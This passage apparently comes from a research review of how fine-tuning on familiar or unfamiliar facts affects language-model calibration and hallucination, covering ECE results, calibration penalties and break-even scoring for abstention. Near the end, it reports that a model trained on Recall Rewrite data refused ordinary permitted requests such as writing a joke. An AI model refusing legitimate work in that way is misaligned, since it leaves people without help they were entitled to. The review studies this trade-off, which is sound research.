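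| Training, with the same known questions in every run | Stores new facts | Practises answering unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Known questions only | No | No |
| Plus new facts as plain statements | Yes | No |
| Plus unknown questions, with a fresh random answer each pass | No | Yes |
| Plus unknown questions, with one fixed answer each | Yes | Yes |

Each run should have the same number of updates and enough restatements for the model to learn the facts it sees as statements. The random answers would still disturb the weights somewhat, so the third run would not be a perfect control. Accuracy on held-out known questions should fall mainly in the second and fourth runs if overwriting causes the lost answers, and mainly in the third and fourth if guessing does.

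The test set should also contain other kinds of known question, and questions about invented subjects that appear in none of the runs. The model should be allowed to decline the questions about invented subjects, and the researcher should record token probability, stated confidence and ECE on them. If SFT teaches guessing, training on unknown questions should make the model decline less often. For the known questions that the model gets wrong, Calderon and colleagues' storage test could show whether the fact is gone or only hard to recall. Repeating the fourth run with self-distillation would show whether this method, which protects old answers, also reduces new guesses.

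## Do familiar or unfamiliar examples make a model overconfident?

Most of the evidence against unfamiliar examples comes from counting wrong answers, without checking how confident the model was in them. Wang and colleagues measured calibration and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that familiar examples make a model overconfident. If they are right, a developer who filters out unfamiliar facts may get a model that makes fewer false statements but whose errors are harder to spot.

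### Worse calibration from familiar data

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on OpenBookQA, a set of four-option questions about elementary science. They sorted the training questions with SliCK and kept only the two extreme categories, HighlyKnown and Unknown. They then built six training sets of equal size, raising the share of HighlyKnown examples from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. They used the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence.

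ECE rose as the share of known examples grew, and calibration worsened even when known examples replaced only a fifth of the unknown ones. The same happened on two tests the model had not trained for, a school science exam (ARC-Challenge) and a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy varied across the six mixtures with no clear pattern.

The researchers then tracked accuracy and confidence during training. With training on known data, accuracy on the test questions levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept climbing, so the gap between them widened. With unknown data, the two rose together. After 600 steps, the model trained on known data had an average confidence above 85% on both its right and wrong answers. The confidence of the model trained on unknown data better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.77.

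Training on known data could make a model overconfident because every HighlyKnown target already matches the model's first choice. The model can lower its loss only by becoming more certain, and it never trains on a case where it was confident and wrong.

The pattern is also fairly robust. It held for Llama 2 13B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and for Llama 3 8B when the researchers updated all its parameters instead of using LoRA. ECE rose with the share of known examples even when Wang and colleagues removed the answer options from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and trained the model to write out the answers.

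### What "unknown" means with four options

The SliCK labels mean something different on multiple-choice questions. A question is labeled Unknown only if all 160 of the model's sampled answers are wrong. If the model guessed evenly among four options, the probability of that would be 0.75^160, or about 1 in 10^20. Questions the model knows nothing about are therefore almost never labeled Unknown. The label mostly goes to questions on which the model firmly prefers a wrong option, or on which the answer key is wrong or debatable.

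Training on such questions gives the model many examples of its own confident mistakes, which is a plausible way to reduce overconfidence. The blind-guess hypothesis of Kang and colleagues concerns a different treatment, such as teaching a model the birth year of someone it has never heard of.

The model's initial calibration also matters, and all of these models were already instruction-tuned. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that six open models were worse calibrated on MMLU after post-training than before. Unfamiliar examples may therefore have corrected overconfidence that Llama 3 8B already had. A base model usually starts better calibrated, so the same examples could make it underconfident.

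A simple calculation shows that training length may also matter. If a model can't tell which of its first choices are wrong, the loss is lowest when its confidence in its first choice equals the share of training targets that agree with it, which is the share of known examples. After ordinary SFT, Llama 3 8B answers about 85% of the OpenBookQA test correctly. Of the six mixtures, the one with 80% known examples should therefore give the best calibration, and the one with none should leave the model far too unsure of its first choices.

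Wang and colleagues found instead that the mixture with no known examples was the best calibrated. Their training may have been too short to reach the point that the calculation describes. At their batch size of two, 600 steps cover only 1,200 examples. Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn unfamiliar examples slowly, so confidence on the unknown data may not have had time to rise. With longer training, a model that memorised those answers could end up overconfident as well, and the published curves can't rule that out.

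### Penalising confidence instead of deleting data

If familiar examples cause overconfidence, deleting some of them should reduce it. Wang and colleagues tried this and got inconsistent results. Deleting 25% of the known examples lowered ECE on ARC-Challenge but raised it on OpenBookQA. Accuracy improved as they deleted more. Deletion also shrinks the training set, which the experiment with six equal-sized mixtures avoided.

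They therefore kept all the data and changed the loss. Their method, CogCalib, labels each example as familiar or unfamiliar during training with the NLL threshold, then adds a calibration penalty only to the familiar ones:

L = cross-entropy + I · α · penalty

I is 1 for a familiar example and 0 otherwise, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty can be label smoothing, a version of label smoothing that acts only when the gap between the top logit and the others exceeds a margin, or a term that rewards higher entropy.

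The main comparison is with temperature scaling, which divides a trained model's logits by one number chosen on held-out questions. This changes the model's confidence but not its answers. The table shows ECE for Llama 3 8B, with the label-smoothing version of CogCalib. The ensemble combines three separately fine-tuned models.

| Dataset | Ordinary SFT | Temperature scaling | Ensemble | CogCalib | Accuracy, SFT → CogCalib |
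|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 0.112 | 0.099 | 0.060 | 0.025 | 84.8% → 85.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.165 | 0.123 | 0.131 | 0.048 | 81.4% → 81.6% |
| WinoGrande, small | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0.148 | 0.089 | 78.0% → 80.1% |
| WinoGrande, medium | 0.148 | 0.115 | 0.101 | 0.041 | 84.5% → 84.5% |
| BoolQ | 0.095 | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.020 | 90.1% → 90.2% |

CogCalib cut ECE by more than half on every dataset without lowering accuracy. It also carried over to new subjects better than temperature scaling. When the training data was OpenBookQA, ECE on MMLU's psychology questions was 0.234 with ordinary SFT, 0.213 with temperature scaling and 0.148 with CogCalib. When the researchers trained on HotpotQA, a set of open-ended questions, and tested on OpenBookQA, temperature scaling raised ECE from 0.127 to 0.407, because the best temperature for open-ended questions was wrong for multiple choice. CogCalib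 lowered ECE to 0.054.

These results support penalizing confidence more clearly than they support the claim about familiarity. Wang and colleagues compared CogCalib with penalizing all examples and with penalizing a random selection of the same size, and CogCalib had better accuracy and calibration than either. However, their published detection rates for the NLL test imply that roughly nine in ten multiple-choice examples counted as familiar over the course of training. On those datasets, CogCalib is therefore close to ordinary label smoothing, which Huang, Lu and colleagues found to lower ECE when they applied it to every example. The familiarity labels could matter more on open questions, where the same calculation gives a familiar share of only 50% to 60%.

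Another method does the reverse for familiar facts. *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning objective that rewards high entropy where the model lacks knowledge and reinforces its confidence where it has mastered the material. Both methods aim to match confidence to accuracy, but they are based on opposite assumptions about whether models are overconfident or underconfident on familiar facts. Either assumption can be right, depending on the questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were consistently underconfident on two sets of questions that they answered very well, and that on another task their overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. A penalty on familiar examples would worsen the calibration of a model that was already underconfident on easy questions.

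### The contrary findings measured something else

The experiments usually cited to show that unfamiliar examples cause overconfidence did not measure ECE. The view is still common. Xu and colleagues, for example, motivate PRISM by arguing that imitating targets beyond a model's reliable knowledge can push it towards reproducing them confidently. The table lists the cited experiments alongside the one by Wang and colleagues.

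| Study | Model before training | Training data | Outcome | Effect of more unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Instruction-tuned, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Multiple choice and short medical answers | ECE from token probabilities | ECE fell |
| Gekhman and colleagues | A PaLM 2 base model | Short questions, up to 50 passes | Accuracy | None with early stopping; accuracy fell after 50 passes |
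| Kaplan and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Short questions | Accuracy on facts known beforehand | Accuracy fell by about 15 points |
| Becker and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | Chat answers | Share of true claims | Biographies became less accurate |
| Kang and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, a base model | Multiple choice | Average probability of each option | Not varied; guesses followed the unfamiliar targets |

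The clearest contrast is with Kaplan and colleagues, who also discarded the middle SliCK categories and trained on HighlyKnown and Unknown examples. They measured the model's accuracy on held-out facts that it had answered reliably, but a drop in that accuracy doesn't show how the model's confidence changed. If accuracy on these facts drops from 93% to 78% and average confidence drops from 0.95 to 0.78, the model has lost knowledge but become better calibrated.

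The studies also differ in task and length of training. Wang and colleagues tested mostly on multiple-choice questions, which include the right answer among the options. In most of the other experiments, the model had to produce a name, a date or a whole biography from memory. The harm that Gekhman and colleagues found appeared only after the model had memorised the unfamiliar examples, probably well beyond the 600 steps that Wang and colleagues tracked.

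### Other studies of training data and confidence

Few other studies have compared SFT datasets by ECE. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B for three passes on equal-sized samples of Alpaca, written by an OpenAI model, and Open Assistant, written by volunteers. They measured ECE on three tasks: predicting a word in ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions.

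Training on Alpaca harmed calibration more than training on Open Assistant. On MMLU, the model trained on Open Assistant was even better calibrated than the base model after the first pass, but its calibration worsened as training went on. Extra passes often changed ECE by only about 0.001 with LoRA but made it visibly worse with full fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues (2023) attribute the difference between the datasets to Open Assistant's greater variety. Alpaca was generated from 175 seed tasks, and its answers are more similar in meaning than those in Open Assistant.

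They did not measure familiarity, so their result has more than one possible explanation. Becker and colleagues found that two thirds of their Open Assistant answers contained at least one claim that Qwen3 4B could not reliably recall. If LLaMA 7B knew even less, then Open Assistant had many unfamiliar facts and did less harm than Alpaca, as Wang and colleagues would predict. But nobody has published a comparable figure for Alpaca and the same model, and variety alone may explain the result.

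*Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) also suggests that variety matters. It reports that instruction-tuned models were overconfident on MMLU whatever data their developers had used. Like Huang, Lu and colleagues, it draws on a theoretical result that links both accuracy and calibration on new data to how varied a model's internal representations are. Fine-tuning can make those representations less varied. The six mixtures may differ in variety as well as familiarity, because HighlyKnown questions may resemble one another more than Unknown ones do. Wang and colleagues matched the sets for size but not for variety.

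Overconfidence also appears in free-form answers, not only in multiple choice. Tan and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo 2, an open model, after each stage of post-training, and found that every one was worse calibrated on TriviaQA than the base model. They cite the overlap between fine-tuning and pretraining data as one of several proposed causes, alongside reward models that favour confident answers. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scoring the model's answers by the base model's token probabilities instead of its own cut ECE on TriviaQA from 0.173 to 0.031. This corrects some of the miscalibration without changing the training data, though ECE on Natural Questions was still 0.246 after the same correction.

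The subject of the questions may limit how much the choice of SFT data can affect calibration. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports that confidence tracked performance closely on science tasks and poorly on commonsense ones, and that SFT largely preserved this pattern from pretraining. A result on OpenBookQA may therefore not carry over to other subjects.

### Different confidence scores move in different directions

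*Confident in a Confidence Score* did not vary familiarity, but it gives the most detailed account of how SFT affects different confidence measures. It found 112 declines and 104 improvements in how well confidence ranks outputs, but only 43 of the declines and 47 of the improvements were statistically significant.

The researchers compared each model's individual outputs after one pass through the training data with those at the end of training. They called an output relatively overconfident if its confidence had risen while its quality had fallen, and relatively underconfident if the reverse had happened. When confidence was measured by average token probability, 51% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, became relatively overconfident and 12% became relatively underconfident. Five of the six models leaned towards overconfidence, while in the sixth, Flan-T5,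 80% of translations became relatively underconfident. When confidence was measured by agreement among samples, most mismatches between changes in confidence and quality were towards underconfidence.

Confidence from token probabilities often rose for reasons unrelated to quality. From one pass to the next, it rose on 51% to 68% of outputs, depending on the model and task. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, 45% of outputs gained confidence without improving, and 8% gained confidence and improved. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' claim that confidence can rise on its own during SFT. On some datasets, outputs more similar to the training data also had slightly higher confidence, but similarity to the training set is not the same as familiarity to the base model.

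These results concern ranking, so they can't substitute for ECE results. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, for example, CalibSFT cut ECE on unfamiliar kinds of reasoning problem from 0.469 to 0.255, but AUROC also fell, from 0.657 to 0.612. *Confident in a Confidence Score* is better read as a warning that results can depend on how confidence is measured. A dataset that looks harmful when measured by token probability could look harmless, or even seem to cause the opposite error, when measured by sample agreement.

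### Can both sides be right?

The form of the answer may explain why these findings seem to conflict. On multiple-choice questions, unfamiliar targets may teach a model to spread its probability over the options, and a spread-out guess is well calibrated. In free text, the same kind of training may teach it to write a definite answer that is probably false. This explanation is inferred from the studies' results, but none of them proposes it, and the evidence supports only part of it.

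The multiple-choice half has some support. Kang and colleagues found that probabilities on unfamiliar questions drifted towards the mix of unfamiliar training targets. We would expect such a drift to produce the lower ECE that Wang and colleagues found on unknown data. The free-text half is consistent with the extra false claims that Becker and colleagues counted in biographies.

The medical results contradict this form of the explanation, because the questions were open-ended and unfamiliar data still gave lower ECE. The evidence is not decisive. A question written for four options can have several reasonable answers once the options are removed, so some examples may have counted as Unknown because the model gave a different acceptable answer. The answers were also short phrases rather than paragraphs. This is still the only free-text test of the six mixtures, and it agrees with the multiple-choice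 results.

A better version distinguishes token probability from wording rather than multiple choice from free text. Unfamiliar examples could lower a model's token probabilities while leaving its wording just as assertive. The invented figures below show how one pair of models could then provide evidence for both sides of the question. Each model answers 100 open questions, 60 familiar and 40 unfamiliar, without hedging.

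| Training data | Familiar questions | Unfamiliar questions | ECE | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | 57 right, confidence 0.98 | 0 right, confidence 0.70 | 0.30 | 43 |
| Many unfamiliar examples | 48 right, confidence 0.85 | 1 right, confidence 0.05 | 0.04 | 51 |

The second model has a much lower ECE but makes more false statements, and a user who sees only the text can't benefit from its low token probabilities. A developer with access to those probabilities could use them to flag or withhold doubtful answers, so which model is preferable depends on whether the product does this.

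This version fits the medical result, since Wang and colleagues computed confidence on open questions from token probabilities. It also agrees with Gao's argument that a model imitating experts can have calibrated probabilities but badly calibrated wording. However, no experiment has varied familiarity and recorded both token probability and expressed certainty in the same model. Stated confidence might also follow token probability, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that both became worse calibrated with post-training in all six of their models.

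Longer training could still reverse the result for token probability, with unfamiliar data improving ECE early and worsening it later. A model that has memorised thousands of unfamiliar answers has learned to assign specific facts a probability near 1, and it may carry some of that confidence over to new questions.

### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would vary familiarity, answer format and training length separately, and measure several kinds of confidence on the same answers. It could go as follows:

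1. Take about 20,000 factual questions with one clear answer each and label them with SliCK in free-text form, using a base model of seven or eight billion parameters. At 170 answers per question, this takes 3.4 million short answers.
2. Build six training sets of equal size, from all HighlyKnown to all Unknown. Keep the mix of question types the same in each, and check that the sets are equally varied. Add a seventh made only of MaybeKnown examples, which Wang and colleagues left out.
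3. Write every set in two formats, with the same facts as open questions and as four-option questions.
4. Fine-tune both the base model and its instruction-tuned version, and save each model after 1, 3, 10 and 50 passes.
5. Test every saved model on the same new questions, in both formats, with permission to decline.

The seven sets, two formats, two starting models and three random seeds come to 84 training runs. Labelling the facts in free-text form means that "unfamiliar" includes facts the model really doesn't know. The researchers should still split the Unknown questions by the entropy of the model's answers, to separate those it doesn't know from those it consistently gets wrong.

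For each test answer, experimenters should record the probability of the tokens that carry the fact, the agreement among repeated samples, the confidence the model states when asked, and whether it hedged or declined to answer. They should ask for stated confidence the same way each time, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

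Besides ECE, the researchers should report average confidence minus accuracy, the measure used in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, which is positive when a model is overconfident. They should do so separately for familiar and unfamiliar test questions, with about 2,000 questions in each group to keep the sampling error on accuracy to roughly two points. The OpenBookQA test has only 500 questions, which gives an error of about three points and makes small differences in ECE there hard to interpret.

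The competing views predict different results on open questions that the base model can't answer:

| View | Overconfidence by token probability | Plainly stated answers that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar examples cause overconfidence | Rises with the familiar share | No clear prediction |
| Unfamiliar examples teach guessing | No clear prediction | Rise with the unfamiliar share |
| Token probability and wording come apart | Rises with the familiar share | Rise with the unfamiliar share |

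If overconfidence, measured by token probability, rose with the share of familiar examples only in the instruction-tuned model, Wang and colleagues' finding would be about repairing earlier post-training. It would then give little reason to keep unfamiliar facts in a base model's first round of SFT. If the ordering of the mixtures reversed between 3 and 50 training passes, the number of passes would explain much of the disagreement. If the ordering held in the four-option format but not on open questions, the original explanation, answer format, would be right, and the medical result would be an exception.

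## How much correct information is given up

Even after a decisive experiment on confidence, developers would have to choose how many right answers to give up to get fewer wrong ones. Most methods that keep unfamiliar facts out of the training targets make the model say less, and some of what it stops saying is true. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false claim does compared with a missing true one.

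### The break-even penalty

Give a model one point for each correct claim, nothing for a refusal, and a penalty of λ points for each false claim:

score = correct − λ · false

At λ = 0 only correct claims matter, and at λ = 1 a false claim cancels a true one. A cautious model that makes fewer claims of both kinds scores higher once λ exceeds

break-even λ = correct claims given up / false claims avoided

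Any penalty λ for wrong answers also sets a confidence above which answering is worthwhile. A model that is right with probability p scores p − λ(1 − p) on average when it answers, which is positive if p is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 0.5 for a penalty of 1 and 0.9 for a penalty of 9.

When Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, the model gave up 6.7 right answers per 100 questions and avoided 34.6 wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, the break-even penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 0.19 points. The matching confidence is 0.16, the share of the abandoned answers that were right (6.7 of 41.3).

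The same calculation works for the models that Becker and colleagues trained on edited answers. Recall Rewrite removes claims that the base model can't recall when questioned, and UNIT_cut removes claims to which the base model assigns low probability. The values in this table are new calculations from the studies' published figures, because the studies don't report break-even penalties.

| Comparison | Correct given up | False avoided | Break-even penalty | Answering pays above |
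|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" against true answers, per 100 short questions | 6.7 | 34.6 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Recall Rewrite against original answers, WildHalu | 1,902 | 1,307 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Recall Rewrite against original answers, biographies | 2,500 | 7,001 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| UNIT_cut against original answers, WildHalu | None (52 gained) | 584 | Ahead at any penalty | – |
| Recall Rewrite against UNIT_cut, WildHalu | 1,954 | 723 | 2.70 | 0.73 |
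| Recall Rewrite against UNIT_cut, biographies | 2,482 | 4,143 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The numbers of false claims are calculated from the reported precision. The model trained on the original answers made 8,059 true claims on WildHalu at 76.6% precision, which implies about 2,460 false ones. This calculation works only if the precision figures pool the claims from all answers. They seem to, because the Recall Rewrite model's precision implies 1,155 false claims, and its average of 2.6 per subject over the 444 WildHalu subjects that both models described gives about 1,154.

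A larger share of the abandoned claims were true on WildHalu because the original model was already right more often there. With OLMo 3 7B, the break-even penalties for Recall Rewrite are similar, about 1.35 on WildHalu and 0.33 on biographies. On biographies, UNIT_cut gave up only 18 true claims and avoided nearly 2,900 false ones, so it does better than the original data at any penalty above 0.006.

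Recall Rewrite loses claims both by refusing and by writing shorter answers. Refusing lost fewer true claims for each false claim avoided. On WildHalu, refusing lost about one true claim per false claim avoided, while shorter answers lost about 1.7. On biographies, the figures were about 0.3 and 0.6.

Two scoring errors bias these results in opposite directions. Gekhman and colleagues scored answers by exact match, but *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) warns that a mismatch isn't necessarily a hallucination. If a tenth of each model's mismatches were acceptable answers, as in the sample that Gekhman and colleagues read, the break-even penalty would rise from 0.19 to about 0.33. On biographies, the fact-checker overrated the model trained on the original answers, because it could mark a vague claim such as "she has released several albums" as true of a person the model had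 invented. Correcting for this would make caution appear to give up less correct information.

All of these figures measure correct and false claims. None of them shows whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy.

### Tests that reward guessing

Common tests set the penalty for a wrong answer at zero. A correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this is why models keep guessing after post-training.

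Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used evaluations. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer containing false claims. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards penalize uncertainty. Judged by accuracy alone, training PaLM 2-S to say "I don't know" appears only to make its performance worse.

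"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a confidence target t to the instructions of existing tests. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns one and "I don't know" earns none. With this penalty, a model that is exactly t confident has the same expected score whether it answers or says "I don't know". A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.

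Stating the target matters because the best behaviour depends on it. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores higher under some scoring rules and a bold one under others, so developers can't agree on which is better. If the target is in the prompt, one model can do best at every target by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds t. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration and propose checking it by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets, which, unlike ECE, doesn't require the model to report a probability. They leave open whether existing models behave this way.

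*Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains why a model that answers everything will make some false statements. If a fifth of the birthdays in the pretraining data appear only once, a base model that fits the data well should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof assumes a form of calibration weaker than a low ECE. OpenAI's summary of the paper adds that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain. Without an outside source, a model can avoid errors on facts like these only by giving up coverage.

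*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same case against binary grading, but also argues that reward models learn a preference for confident, fluent answers from the people who rate the training examples. If so, changing how the public tests are scored would not stop reward models from encouraging guessing.

Results from OLMo 3 7B are evidence against a strong version of the argument, in which post-training pushes models to guess as long as the main tests reward guessing. Becker and colleagues scored the developers' checkpoints on 500 biographies. The model declined to write 9 of them after SFT, 200 after preference optimisation and 229 after reinforcement learning. Its false claims fell from roughly 10,500 to 6,200 and then 4,500, while its true claims rose from 4,638 to 5,230 and then fell to 4,860. The final model therefore scores higher than the SFT checkpoint whatever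 the penalty for false claims, and this happened without any change to the leaderboards. We can't tell from this comparison which part of the later training was responsible, and the later stages had much less effect on WildHalu.

Some researchers would leave the tests unchanged and tell a finished model the payoffs. *I-CALM* (2026) does this in the prompt of a model whose internals the user can't access. The model still needs a usable estimate of its own accuracy to meet any stated target. A rule to answer only when confidence is above 0.75 would probably let through most errors of the model that Wang and colleagues trained only on familiar examples, since its average confidence was above 85% even when it was wrong.

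A single penalty also treats all mistakes alike, even though a wrong birth year in a biography does less harm than a wrong drug dose. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this but defend an explicit target as a practical compromise, because the ideal penalty would differ by question, product and group of users.

### Answers lost and facts never learned

The break-even sum covers only one of the two losses from selecting data by familiarity. A cautious model may stop giving answers that the base model could have given, and it may fail to learn new facts that the original targets would have taught.

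In one example from Becker and colleagues, the model trained on the original answers made 21 claims about Lovenox, a drug that prevents blood clots, and all were supported. The Recall Rewrite model declined to answer. It refused 55 times on WildHalu, including 31 times on subjects where the original model was less than 40% accurate and 8 times on subjects where the original model was at least 70% accurate.

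The Recall Rewrite model also refused some requests that involve no disputed facts, such as writing a joke about a tax official, and the claim counts don't include these lost answers. On the 30 instruction-following prompts that it refused, it scored 13.3%, compared with 66.7% for the model trained on the original answers. In its training data, 31% of the examples rewritten as refusals had original answers containing code, compared with 14% of the other examples. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding a refusal when the rewriter has removed no claim, which would recover some coverage without adding unfamiliar facts.

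Facts that a model never learns because they were edited out of its training data are harder to count. One Open Assistant prompt quotes a few lines of lyrics and asks for the song. The human answer correctly names "Dear Prudence" by the Beatles, but all ten of Qwen3 4B's answers named a U2 song. Recall Rewrite therefore replaced the human answer with a refusal, so the edited data could not correct the model's mistake.

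Factual tests rarely show this loss because they mostly cover facts outside the training set. Gekhman and colleagues trained PaLM 2-S on a set in which half the facts were unfamiliar. Early stopping left most of the roughly 3,070 new facts unlearned. Training for 50 passes taught the model all of them but lowered its accuracy on other questions from 43.0% to 38.8%.

Whether the new facts justify losing 4.2 points depends on how often users ask for them. Suppose a share s of users' questions ask for one of the new facts in its training wording, and the rest resemble the test questions. The model trained for 50 passes gets 100s + 38.8(1 − s) questions right out of 100, and a model that learned none of the new facts gets 43.0(1 − s) right. Longer training gives more right answers once s exceeds about 4%. The penalty for errors doesn't change this threshold, because both models answer every question,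 so the one with more right answers has fewer wrong ones. If users word their questions differently and the model then recalls only half of the new facts, the threshold rises to about 8%.

### Which uses suit which approach

Keeping unfamiliar facts in the targets is reasonable when people check the output and want ideas to follow up, as in brainstorming or early research. The penalty for a wrong answer may then be below 0.2, and even the well-targeted refusals of PaLM 2-S would do more harm than good. UNIT_cut is still a good choice for long answers because it removed many false claims and almost no true ones. UNIT_ref, which keeps every claim and lists the doubtful ones, also suits readers who are willing to check.

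For a general assistant, a false claim might do about as much harm as a true one does good. With that weighting, UNIT_cut is better on WildHalu, and Recall Rewrite is better on biographies, many of which are about obscure people. A developer could therefore edit training data strictly where the base model knows little and lightly elsewhere.

Familiarity selection alone isn't enough for a product that answers medical or legal questions without supervision. The product also needs to be able to refuse, and it needs sources it can quote. If a true claim earns one point, a model scores higher by refusing once the penalty for a false claim exceeds the model's ratio of true to false claims. For Recall Rewrite, the most precise of the five models that Becker and colleagues fine-tuned on Open Assistant data, this ratio is 5.3 on WildHalu and 1.3 on biographies. At a penalty of 9, which corresponds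 to a confidence target of 0.9, all five would score below a model that refused every prompt.

Most questions to a company assistant are about facts that no base model has learned, so leaving those facts out altogether would defeat its purpose. Its developer can reasonably exclude them from SFT targets only if continued pretraining or retrieval supplies them instead. If SFT is the only option, self-distillation is the safer way to teach them, since Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost far fewer of its old facts that way.

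Becker and colleagues point out that their models have no confidence threshold to adjust after training, so each one has a fixed balance between caution and coverage. If a product can read token probabilities, its developer can withhold answers below a chosen probability and set a different threshold for each use. That developer needs well-calibrated probabilities more than well-placed refusals. It then makes sense to keep some unfamiliar examples, as the results of Wang and colleagues would favour, provided that measuring ECE on the product's own questions confirms the benefit.
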